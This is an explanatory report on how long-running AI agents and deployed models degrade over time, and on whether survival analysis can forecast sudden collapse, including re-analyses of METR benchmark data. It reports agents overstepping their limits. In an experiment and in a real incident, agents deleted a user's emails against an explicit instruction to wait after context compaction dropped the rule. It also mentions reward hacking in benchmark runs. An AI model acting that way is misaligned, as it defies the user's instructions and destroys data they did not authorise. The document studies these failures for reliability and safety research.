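# How long-running AI agents and ageing deployed models degrade, and whether survival analysis can predict sudden collapse

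## What degrades, on which clock, and what asymmetric means

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it call tools, read the results and choose its next action, often for hours without a person stepping in. Agents and other deployed models can get worse after release even when the model itself doesn't change. Medical researchers and engineers use survival analysis, a branch of statistics, to study the time until a death or a breakdown. Researchers want to know whether it can also estimate an agent's risk of sudden collapse, and whether an agent's competence and its adherence to rules decline together.

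In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI offers for download. Once a session had passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the software replaced the history with a summary. A scripted message such as "continue" then told the agent to go on, without giving it permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the rule was missing from the summary. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten, which would have looked like normal work to anyone glancing at the screen.

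A similar failure had occurred in real use before the experiment. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, watched the open-source assistant OpenClaw delete emails against her instructions. She blamed the same kind of summary in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

The missing sentence does not fully explain the deletions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Perhaps the summary had also changed what the job appeared to be, and repeating the rule did not always undo that change.

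### Why a fixed model can still change

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The weights normally don't change after release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights behind a given model identifier. It also warns that the systems around the model, such as request routing and safety classifiers, can change, which occasionally alters behaviour slightly.

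But output depends on input as well as weights, and an agent's input keeps changing. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop, assembles that input. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

The harness has to fit everything into the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model learned from in training. Each response becomes part of the next input, so old mistakes and long tool outputs stay in the window. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect known as "context rot". A long enough run fills even a large window, such as the million tokens that Anthropic's *Models overview*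 lists for current Claude models.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the context with a shorter summary. Most harnesses do this when the window is 90 to 95% full, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Compaction makes room, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* adds that response quality degrades as a conversation grows. But the summary leaves things out, which is another source of decline. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later. The summary is also a new text in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. The inbox session fits this description fairly well, since the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a job of deleting.

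Some agents also have stored memory: notes, extracted facts or old transcripts that outlast a session. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, divide its working into four parts (writing, storing, retrieving and using) and describe its growth with a short formula:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

M(t) is the memory at session t, H(t) is that session's dialogue, and U is the procedure that writes the new memory. θ denotes the procedure's settings, including its prompts and the model that does the writing. Each memory is built from the previous one, so if U rewrites its notes every session, a detail dropped once is unavailable to later rewrites. The system also has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what questions will come up in later sessions. Storing every word avoids that problem, but the right entry becomes harder to retrieve as similar entries accumulate.

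A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026, a release date of 1 September 2026 and retirement no sooner than 1 September 2027. The model's knowledge was therefore about two months old at release and will be at least fourteen months old at retirement. Upgrading does not necessarily provide newer knowledge, since Anthropic lists the same June 2026 cutoff for the model's successor, Fable 5.2.

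### Three channels and three clocks

A deployed system that is left alone can get worse through accumulated context and memory, stale knowledge, or data drift. The last two both happen because the world changes, and people often conflate them.

Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when customers start asking about a new product or send files in a new format. Knowledge goes stale when the correct answer to a question changes, even if the question doesn't. For example, doctors may change the treatment they recommend for a disease. The two are hard to separate in records of real use because both grow with time since training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which deals with questions about statutes, reviews earlier work in which language models did progressively worse on text from further beyond their training period. It also covers FreshBench, a test built from dated articles and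 papers. FreshBench's developers called the decline after a model's release "temporal degeneration" and found that newer models, though more capable, often declined faster.

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an agent acts, whatever the cause. It is a symptom that any of the three channels can produce.

The evidence suggests that a model's accuracy declines gradually as the facts it is asked about get newer. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and sorted the results by the year of the guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line towards the newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found a similar decline across successive versions of software libraries. Among models whose cutoff fell within the range of versions, scores on the changing parts of the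 libraries dropped by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff, and by a further 8.3 points beyond it. The paper attributes this to recent releases having had little time to appear in other people's code, and so in the training data. Both papers compare accuracy on older and newer facts rather than following one model over several years, so they give only indirect evidence about decline in service. Still, if users keep asking about current matters, a fixed model's accuracy should decline in much the same way.

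Letting a model look things up only partly solves the problem of outdated knowledge, because the documents it finds may be outdated too. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without any document.

These channels run on different clocks:

| What accumulates or changes | Clock | What sets it back |
|---|---|---|
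| Context: the window fills, then a summary replaces older text | Steps within a run | Starting a new run |
| Stored memory: notes grow, compete and go through rewrites | Sessions | Clearing or repairing the memory |
| Stale knowledge: correct answers move away from the training data | Calendar time | A model with a later cutoff; current documents help in part |
| Data drift: requests move away from the training data | Calendar time | Retraining on recent data |

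A step is one action or one turn of conversation. A session is one period of use, after which the context is normally cleared but any stored memory remains. Calendar time passes whether or not anyone uses the system.

*Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* (2015) notes that car warranties usually count both calendar time and mileage, because a car deteriorates with both age and use. *Modelling time to event with observations made at arbitrary times* (2011) stresses that a survival model gives different estimates on different time scales. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon while its knowledge hardly ages. A support chatbot that holds short conversations may run for a year without filling its context window. If an analyst plots the coding agent's failures by date, they may look randomly scattered even though most come late in a run.

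Operators rarely leave a system alone, which makes ageing harder to identify. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this was one of three changes that made the product worse that spring, while direct access to the same models was unaffected. At first the company had trouble telling the complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. Anyone reading those complaints a year later could easily mistake the problem for ageing. Zhu and colleagues distinguish ageing caused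 by accumulation from ageing caused by events, such as a changed fact or a replacement model. The distinction is useful here because a decline that starts on the day of an update is a different problem from one that builds up with use.

### Three meanings of asymmetric

The claim that agents degrade asymmetrically can mean three things. Each is a hypothesis, and each could hold without the others.

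**Safety declines at a different rate from performance.** Performance here means success at the task; safety means keeping to the rules and avoiding harm along the way. A plausible mechanism, which Salle and colleagues point out, is that a coding agent can re-read its progress from saved files, whereas a standing rule (one the user typed at the start and meant to hold for the whole run) may exist only in the context. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, also distinguishes between kinds of safety rule. An organisation's own rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, may exist only in the context. A norm such as not disclosing a customer's social security number also has support from training, which a summary cannot delete, so adherence to the two kinds of rule might decline at different rates.

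Task performance could also degrade faster than rule-following, since an agent too confused to finish anything may break few rules. Comparing the two rates requires a common measure, because a ten-point drop in a test score and ten more broken rules per hundred runs are different quantities. One workable choice is to record the time to the first failed task and the time to the first broken rule on the same clock.

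**Visible signs of health outlast hidden ones.** The visible signs are fluent replies, finished jobs and an absence of complaints. The hidden ones include whether the rule is still in the context and whether the result the agent reports exists. Anthropic's guide to evaluation gives the example of a booking agent that reports a booked flight, where the check is whether the database contains a reservation. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in a memory system that kept its full history. As similar entries piled up, the model seldom declined to answer and increasingly gave a value belonging to somebody else. Their prompt asked for the value alone, which makes a model less likely to answer that it doesn't know, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

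The inbox experiment contains a clearer example. Wang and colleagues found the rule in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Of the 75 sessions that lost the rule, the agent deleted emails in 28 and deleted nothing in the other 47. A log of deletions would not distinguish those 47 from the sessions where the rule survived. The hypothesis would be weakened if agents typically hesitated or asked odd questions some time before they broke a rule, because those visible signs would give early warning.

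**Decline is slow and then sudden.** This sense of "asymmetric" matters for collapse, meaning a large loss of performance or rule-keeping within a short time after a period of apparently normal work. Compaction could plausibly cause a collapse, because a single summary can remove a rule. The pattern is not universal, as the near-straight line for medical guidelines on the calendar clock shows.

When a hundred agents each collapse abruptly but at different times, their average score falls smoothly, which hides the collapses. A pass/fail chart has the opposite problem, showing a sudden break even when an agent's score declines gradually past the pass mark. Testing this hypothesis therefore requires following individual runs with a measure finer than pass or fail.

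### Hazard, survival and censoring

The hazard is the chance that a run fails at the next step or moment, given that it has not failed so far. Suppose that 1,000 runs start together, 100 fail in the first hour, and 90 of the remaining 900 fail in the second. The hazard is 10% in both hours, so the agent did not become any safer to rely on, even though fewer runs failed in the second hour.

The survival function, S(t), is the chance of no failure up to time t. Here it is 90% after one hour and 81% after two. It can never rise, so a falling survival curve is not evidence that an agent is wearing out. Evidence of wear would require a rising hazard. For example, if 180 of the 900 had failed in the second hour, the hazard would have doubled to 20%.

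Many runs stop before they fail, because the task is finished, the budget runs out or the study ends. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that its time to failure is known only to be longer than the time observed. If 300 of the 900 surviving runs complete their tasks at the end of the first hour, and 60 of the other 600 fail in the second, the hazard is still 10%, because only 600 runs were still going. Dividing 60 by 900 would give less than 7% and make the agent seem to have improved with time.

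This correction assumes that the runs that drop out were just as likely to fail as the ones that stay. That is often doubtful with agents, because a user who sees an agent start to wander off task may well stop it, which removes from the count a run that was about to fail.

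## How survival analysis describes gradual and sudden failure

The hour-by-hour arithmetic above extends to a run of any length. Count time in steps, and write h(t) for the hazard at step t. To survive t steps a run has to survive each of them in turn, so the survival function is a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates each hazard h from the runs still under observation, then multiplies the values of 1 − h together to estimate the survival curve. It assumes nothing about the curve's shape.

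Papers on agents often use a simpler formula, p^N, for the chance of getting N steps right when each has probability p. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that at p = 0.99 this chance falls below one half at 69 steps. The product formula doesn't require the steps to be independent or equally risky, as p^N does, because h(t) is already conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded.

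The simpler formula, which assumes a constant hazard, often fits anyway. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success fell this way in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Anyone who claims that agents collapse should therefore first check that a constant hazard doesn't explain the data. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 of them without an error, which can look like a collapse even though the hazard never rises.

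### Curves with falling, constant and rising hazards

When time runs continuously, the hazard becomes a rate, such as 1% per minute. Analysts usually describe it with one of a few standard curves:

| Curve | S(t) | Hazard h(t) | Behaviour of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−t/λ) | 1/λ | Constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/λ)^k) | (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1) | Falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
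| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/λ)^k) | (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1) / (1 + (t/λ)^k) | Falls if k ≤ 1; rises and then falls if k > 1 |

Here λ stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and k sets its shape. The exponential curve is a Weibull curve with k = 1. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used the other two curves in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, which measured how long language models keep to a correct answer while a user challenges it.

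Three hypothetical agents whose failures follow Weibull curves show how much the shape parameter k matters. Half of each agent's runs survive for at least 60 minutes, so the fraction surviving to t minutes is S(t) = 0.5^((t/60)^k).

| | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at 10 minutes | 79% | 89% | 98% |
| Survival at 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Survival at 240 minutes | 20% | 6% | 0.0015% |
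| Hazard at 10 minutes | 1.4% per minute | 1.2% per minute | 0.4% per minute |
| Hazard at 240 minutes | 0.4% per minute | 1.2% per minute | 9.2% per minute |

A ten-minute trial would rank the agent with k = 2 as the safest and the one with k = 0.6 as the worst. After four hours, however, only about one in 65,000 of the k = 2 agent's runs is still going, compared with a fifth of the k = 0.6 agent's. The chance that a run which has lasted one hour will last a second is 70% if k = 0.6, 50% if k = 1, and 12.5% if k = 2.

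Early data hardly constrain the later part of the survival curve. A log-logistic curve with k = 2 and the same 60-minute median gives 97% survival at ten minutes, one percentage point below the corresponding Weibull. But its hazard peaks at one hour and then falls, and 6% of runs survive four hours. An analyst who had only ten-minute trials could reasonably fit either curve, yet the two forecasts of survival at four hours would differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. Survival analysis can estimate the risk of a late collapse only if some runs have lasted long enough to collapse, or there is another reason to trust the curve.

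### Why unlike tasks make the hazard seem to fall

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy tasks, on which an agent fails at a constant 1% per step, and 500 hard tasks, on which it fails at a constant 20% per step. On the first step 105 runs fail, so the pooled hazard is 10.5%. After 20 steps, about 409 of the easy tasks and only 6 of the hard ones are still running, so the pooled hazard is about 1.3%. It has fallen by a factor of eight because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the agent has not become more reliable on either kind of task.

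Statisticians call this kind of unobserved difference frailty, and it multiplies one task's hazard relative to another's. The term comes from a demography paper, *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979). *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives several examples, including released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend as time passes. This could happen without any individual's risk changing if some had reformed and the rest mostly returned to prison early.

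Lesniewski (2026) states the general rule in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, where the "failures" are borrowers who pay off their loans early:

rate of change of pooled hazard = average rate of change of individual hazards − variance of individual hazards

The averages here are over the survivors. A variance can't be negative, so mixing unlike cases always pulls the pooled hazard down. Every task's hazard could therefore be rising while the pooled hazard stayed flat or fell, which is the dangerous case for anyone who wants warning of a collapse. Vaupel and colleagues similarly concluded that methods that ignore frailty underestimate how fast individual people age.

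This report therefore uses k for the Weibull shape within a task and κ for the shape of a curve fitted across different tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, if tasks differ only by a frailty unrelated to their length, a given κ is compatible with any k equal to or above it. So if κ = 0.7, the hazard within each task may be falling, constant or rising. Most published shape estimates for AI agents began with curves fitted across tasks, which is why the re-analyses in the next section disagree.

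Running each task more than once helps. In the example above, 41% of all runs last 20 steps. If the tasks were all equally hard, two runs of the same task would both last that long 17% of the time. The actual figure is 33%, because the successes are concentrated in the easy tasks. Zhao shows how to convert this agreement between runs into an estimate of k. The conversion assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as a short task made of those steps alone, which may well be false.

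In *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis*, Liu (2026) argues that one event per person can never reveal an individual's own hazard, however many people are in the study. Medical researchers usually face this limit because a patient dies only once. An agent's hazard is easier to estimate because a researcher can start the same task a hundred times.

### Three models of collapse

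**A smoothly rising hazard** corresponds to a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k above 1. At k = 2, the hazard doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles. Failures bunch together because the risk has become high, not because a specific event triggers them. This would be a natural model if each additional page of context made an agent slightly more error-prone.

With a **change-point or threshold**, the hazard is low until some moment and then jumps. Suppose it is 0.1% per step for the first 200 steps and 5% afterwards. About 82% of runs survive the first 200 steps, and half of those fail within the next 14. The trigger may be a date, a step number, or some quantity crossing a limit, such as the context window filling to the point where the harness compacts it. The inbox experiment, where deletions began only after the summary, looks like an example.

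Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run as clean, contaminated (carrying an error forward) or failed. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% do. Judging by this example, whose rates are invented, an agent's ability to notice and undo its mistakes could matter more than how often it makes them.

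Some evidence supports the last model. In results collected by Wang, Wen and colleagues, edits by a coding agent running on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. But frailty could produce the same gap, because a hard task makes both the first and second failures more likely.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by frailty. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. A constant hazard would imply 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, would have put the result above 33.0%. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in their errors, but the individual steps of the longer tasks may just have been harder. The average over ten models did not show the same pattern. It fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above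 the 34% that a constant hazard would imply. Part of that difference is a frailty effect that comes from averaging unlike models.

A survival curve alone is not enough to tell which model is right. In the three-state illustration without recovery, the pooled hazard is zero on the first step, about 1.1% after ten steps and 2.5% after fifty, and it never exceeds 3%. That looks like gradual wear, even though each run's hazard jumps from zero to 5% in a single step. The pooled hazard would also rise smoothly if different runs reached a threshold at different times.

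Some further data would tell the models apart:

- **The time of each event.** An analyst can plot the hazard against steps since the start, steps since compaction and steps since the first error. If a threshold or an error is responsible, the jump should be sharpest when time is counted from that event.
- **Runs with the trigger moved.** If collapse follows the filling of the window, then halving the window should bring it forward. A hazard that depends only on the number of steps should not change.
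- **Runs with an error inserted.** A researcher can copy a clean run, plant an error in one copy at a random point and continue both. A higher hazard in the altered copy supports the contamination model, and more so if correcting the error brings the hazard back down. Comparing copies of the same run also removes frailty.

Survival analysis needs a better measure of failure time than the moment when somebody notices the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues had the model Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and locate where each fault entered. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run's length. Dating such failures by their symptoms will produce an estimated hazard that rises late, and much of that rise will reflect the delay before symptoms appear.

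### Rule-breaking and task failure as competing risks

An agent can fail at its task or break a rule, and whichever comes first may end the run. Statisticians call these competing risks and give each its own hazard. Write h_task(t) for the chance that the first failure comes at step t and is a task failure, given no failure of either kind so far, and h_rule(t) for the same chance of a broken rule. If the two never happen on the same step, the chance of surviving both is

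S(t) = product of (1 − h_task(u) − h_rule(u)) for u from 1 to t

This gives a precise version of the claim that safety and performance decline at different rates. Let

R(t) = h_rule(t) / h_task(t)

Degradation is asymmetric if R, the ratio of the rule-breaking hazard to the task-failure hazard, changes over time. Suppose an agent fails at its task at a constant 2% per step and breaks a rule at a constant 0.1% per step. Task failure is twenty times as common, but R stays at 0.05, so there is no asymmetry. If compaction then raises the rule-breaking hazard to 1% and doesn't change the task-failure hazard, R rises to 0.5. If compaction instead raised both hazards tenfold, the agent would be far worse but R would be unchanged, so R is only informative alongside the two hazards.

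Counting the runs that contain a broken rule does not measure how likely an agent is to break a rule at each step. Suppose two agents both break rules at 0.5% per step over a 50-step task, but one fails at the task itself at 1% per step and the other at 10%. If the first failure of either kind ends the run, the more competent agent breaks a rule in about 18% of its runs and the less competent one in about 5%, because most of the less competent agent's runs end before it has had much chance to break a rule. A safety benchmark scored this way would give the less competent agent the better score.

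Frailty can also distort R. Vaupel and Yashin note that cancer is more common than heart failure at younger ages and less common at older ones. They show that this could happen even if everyone had the same risk of heart failure and nobody's relative risks ever changed, as long as some people were much more susceptible to cancer and died of it early. Similarly, if an agent is much more likely to break a rule on a few tasks, those runs will end first and R will fall, even if the agent has become no less likely to break a rule on any given task. Researchers can guard against this by running the same tasks repeatedly. They can also let test runs continue in a sandbox after the first failure, so that they can time both kinds of failure in the same run.

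### Covariates that change during a run

Regression models relate the hazard to covariates, which are measured facts about a run, such as which model it uses or how full its context window is. The best known is the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape, x is the covariate, and β measures its effect. The Cox model's proportional-hazards assumption means that if switching on a tool doubles the hazard at step 5, it also doubles the hazard at step 500.

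In an accelerated-failure-time model, covariates rescale the survival time instead of the hazard. The model sets log T = μ + σε, where T is the time to failure, μ depends on the covariates, ε is random variation and σ sets how widely the times spread. A covariate might halve every survival time, moving failures at 60 and 240 minutes to 30 and 120. This can differ a lot from doubling the hazard. For the agent with k = 2, doubling the hazard moves the median from 60 minutes to about 42, while halving the times moves it to 30, which is equivalent to quadrupling the hazard.

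The proportional-hazards assumption fits collapse poorly, because a cause that acts only after some trigger doesn't multiply the hazard by the same factor throughout. The assumption also failed a check on real data, in which Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change of meaning between consecutive user messages affected the hazard by different amounts at different turns of the conversation.

Time-varying covariates get round part of this problem. The analyst makes one row of data for each step of each run, with the covariates as they stood at that step and a note of whether the run failed there. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, using 84,540 runs of a game modelled on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. They fitted a logistic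 regression to the rows:

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α(t) + βx

A separate α for every step lets the baseline hazard take any shape. The 82.4% of agents that never took the small reward count as censored at the end of the game. The covariates described the experimental conditions and the model, but the same layout could also include how full the context window is or how many compactions have occurred.

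Such a model is easier to use for explaining failures than for forecasting them. To predict the hazard at step 300 from how full the context window is, the analyst first has to predict how full it will be at step 300. If the window fills at the same pace in every run, no regression can separate its effect from that of the step count. Separating them would require an experiment in which some runs start with the window partly full. A full window may also be a symptom of failure, because an agent stuck in a loop produces a lot of text.

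### Where AI systems break the assumptions

**Failures are often repairable.** NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook from the US standards agency, uses hazard rates only for the first failures of things that nobody repairs. For repairable systems, it uses a rate of repeated failures. A coding agent may fail a test, fix the code and carry on. An analyst must therefore either choose an event that the agent can't undo, such as deleting an email, or model the repeated failures.

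Restarting an agent also does not reliably fix it. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An analyst who treats each restarted agent as new will therefore tend to overestimate how well restarting works.

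**Failures come in groups.** Thousands of agents may share one model, one harness and one provider, but the usual margins of error assume that runs fail independently once their covariates are known. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 58 failed runs, 26 of which had ended when the provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A survival curve drawn from those runs would largely measure the filter. When a fault strikes every copy of an agent at once, observing a thousand copies for one day may reveal little more about that fault than observing one copy.

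**Versions change during a study.** Liu notes that classical survival models assume the process generating a subject's risk stays the same throughout the study. A study of Claude Code that spanned the arrival of the March 2026 bug would have mixed data from two different products. The standard remedy is to censor each deployment on the day of an update and start a new record for the new version. This works if the timing of the update is unrelated to the agent's performance. If operators replace an agent because it has started to malfunction, censoring removes the failures that the study was designed to measure.

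Frequent updates also limit what anyone can learn about how a system ages in calendar time. If a provider changes a system every two months, no version reaches its twelfth month, so any estimate of the hazard at that age depends entirely on the assumed shape of the hazard curve.

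## Re-analyses of benchmark results: does the risk of failure rise or fall during a task?

The debate about whether an agent's hazard rises or falls has drawn mostly on one set of data, the benchmark runs of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. METR publishes the outcome of each run, so anyone can fit a survival curve to them. In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, concluded from METR's results that the hazard is roughly constant. By February 2026 he thought that it falls. In November 2026 Zhao argued that the curve behind this second conclusion cannot show a falling hazard, and that the hazard within a task may be rising. Ord and Zhao largely agree on the numbers but disagree about whether comparing short tasks with long ones can reveal what happens during a long one.

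### METR's tasks and the time horizon

METR's agents attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each agent then makes six independent runs at every task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is log-logistic:

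S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^κ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The shape parameter κ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/κ), which is a quarter of h when κ = 1.

Time in this formula is human working time. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may never have worked for two hours. A hazard fitted to these data is a failure rate per minute of human work, and converting it to a rate per step or per thousand tokens of context requires further data.

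The data also cover only one kind of failure, because METR records only whether the agent completed the task. Each run starts afresh, so the results contain nothing about memory that builds up over many sessions or knowledge that goes stale over months. They also contain little about safety. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent games the scoring instead of doing the work, and re-score runs where they find it. The new score doesn't show when the agent broke a rule, so nobody can use these outcomes to compare the rule-breaking hazard with the task-failure hazard.

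METR has released two versions of the relevant data. Time Horizon 1.0, from March 2025, has 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, has 228. The newer version already measures the best models poorly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the model was close to exhausting the benchmark. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

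*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, presented new evaluations in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. The re-analyses below all use the older data. In a research note on modelling choices, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in that data, none longer than 30 hours, so it cannot show a hazard that rises only after a week's worth of human work.

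### The case for a constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

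The hypothesis makes a prediction that METR's figures can check. Under a constant hazard, the ratio of any two horizons depends only on the two success rates:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the formula's prediction given the noise. The same formula puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under a minute.

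Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes, because an agent that could repair a failed subtask could still complete the task.

The evidence for this was fairly thin. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential mainly because it is simpler, with one parameter instead of two, and he called for a formal comparison. He also noticed that the exponential didn't fit the results for human professionals. They succeeded on about half of the tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have left them with about 6% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at correcting errors. Or, as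 Ord pointed out, the human curve may average together people of differing ability, which would make the hazard appear to fall even if each person's hazard were constant. He added in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on an AI agent's curve, a possibility that is central to much of the later argument.

METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. In the web version of the essay, Ord argues that this implies the hazard is halving at the same rate at every point in a task, whatever the shape of the survival curve. That is true if the hazard is constant, but not in general. If the hazard follows a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, halving it everywhere multiplies every horizon by about 3.2 rather than 2. The matching rates do suggest that the survival curve for newer models is stretched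 along the time axis but has the same shape.

### The case for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. He found a shape parameter κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Values below 1 imply that the risk of failure falls during a task.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He estimated κ at about 0.6 for the typical agent and noted that it had barely changed as models improved over the years, because almost all the progress had come from stretching the curve.

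The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon, as the Weibull formula shows:

| | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 (typical agent) | κ = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 15% | 5% |
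| 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | about 1/1,160 | about 1/93,000 |

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, moving from κ = 1 to κ = 0.6 shortens the 99% horizon from about ten minutes to 37 seconds, but makes very long tasks look much more achievable. If a κ below 1 did describe what happens inside a task, late collapse would be less of a concern, because an agent that had got through the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next hour.

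Hamilton's fits did not show that the Weibull was the right curve. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, and the two differ greatly at the extremes. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. He leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he concluded that nobody knows how long a task can be before an agent's reliability drops below 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

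The two curves agree on the direction of the hazard. METR's own log-logistic curve already implied a falling hazard for many models before anyone fitted a Weibull to the data, because a log-logistic hazard also falls throughout when κ is 1 or less.

### Why a curve across tasks can't settle the question

METR's curve compares different tasks, from those that take people a few minutes at its left end to those that take them a day at its right end. It does not follow any single task from beginning to end, so inferring the hazard within a task from the curve's slope requires accounting for how the tasks differ.

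Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the pooled hazard fall, and Zhao proves that this frailty effect could account for the entire apparent decline. Whenever κ is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly METR's log-logistic curve or the Weibull curve. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed widely in difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted across them gave κ = 0.53, which is below the range Hamilton found for leading models.

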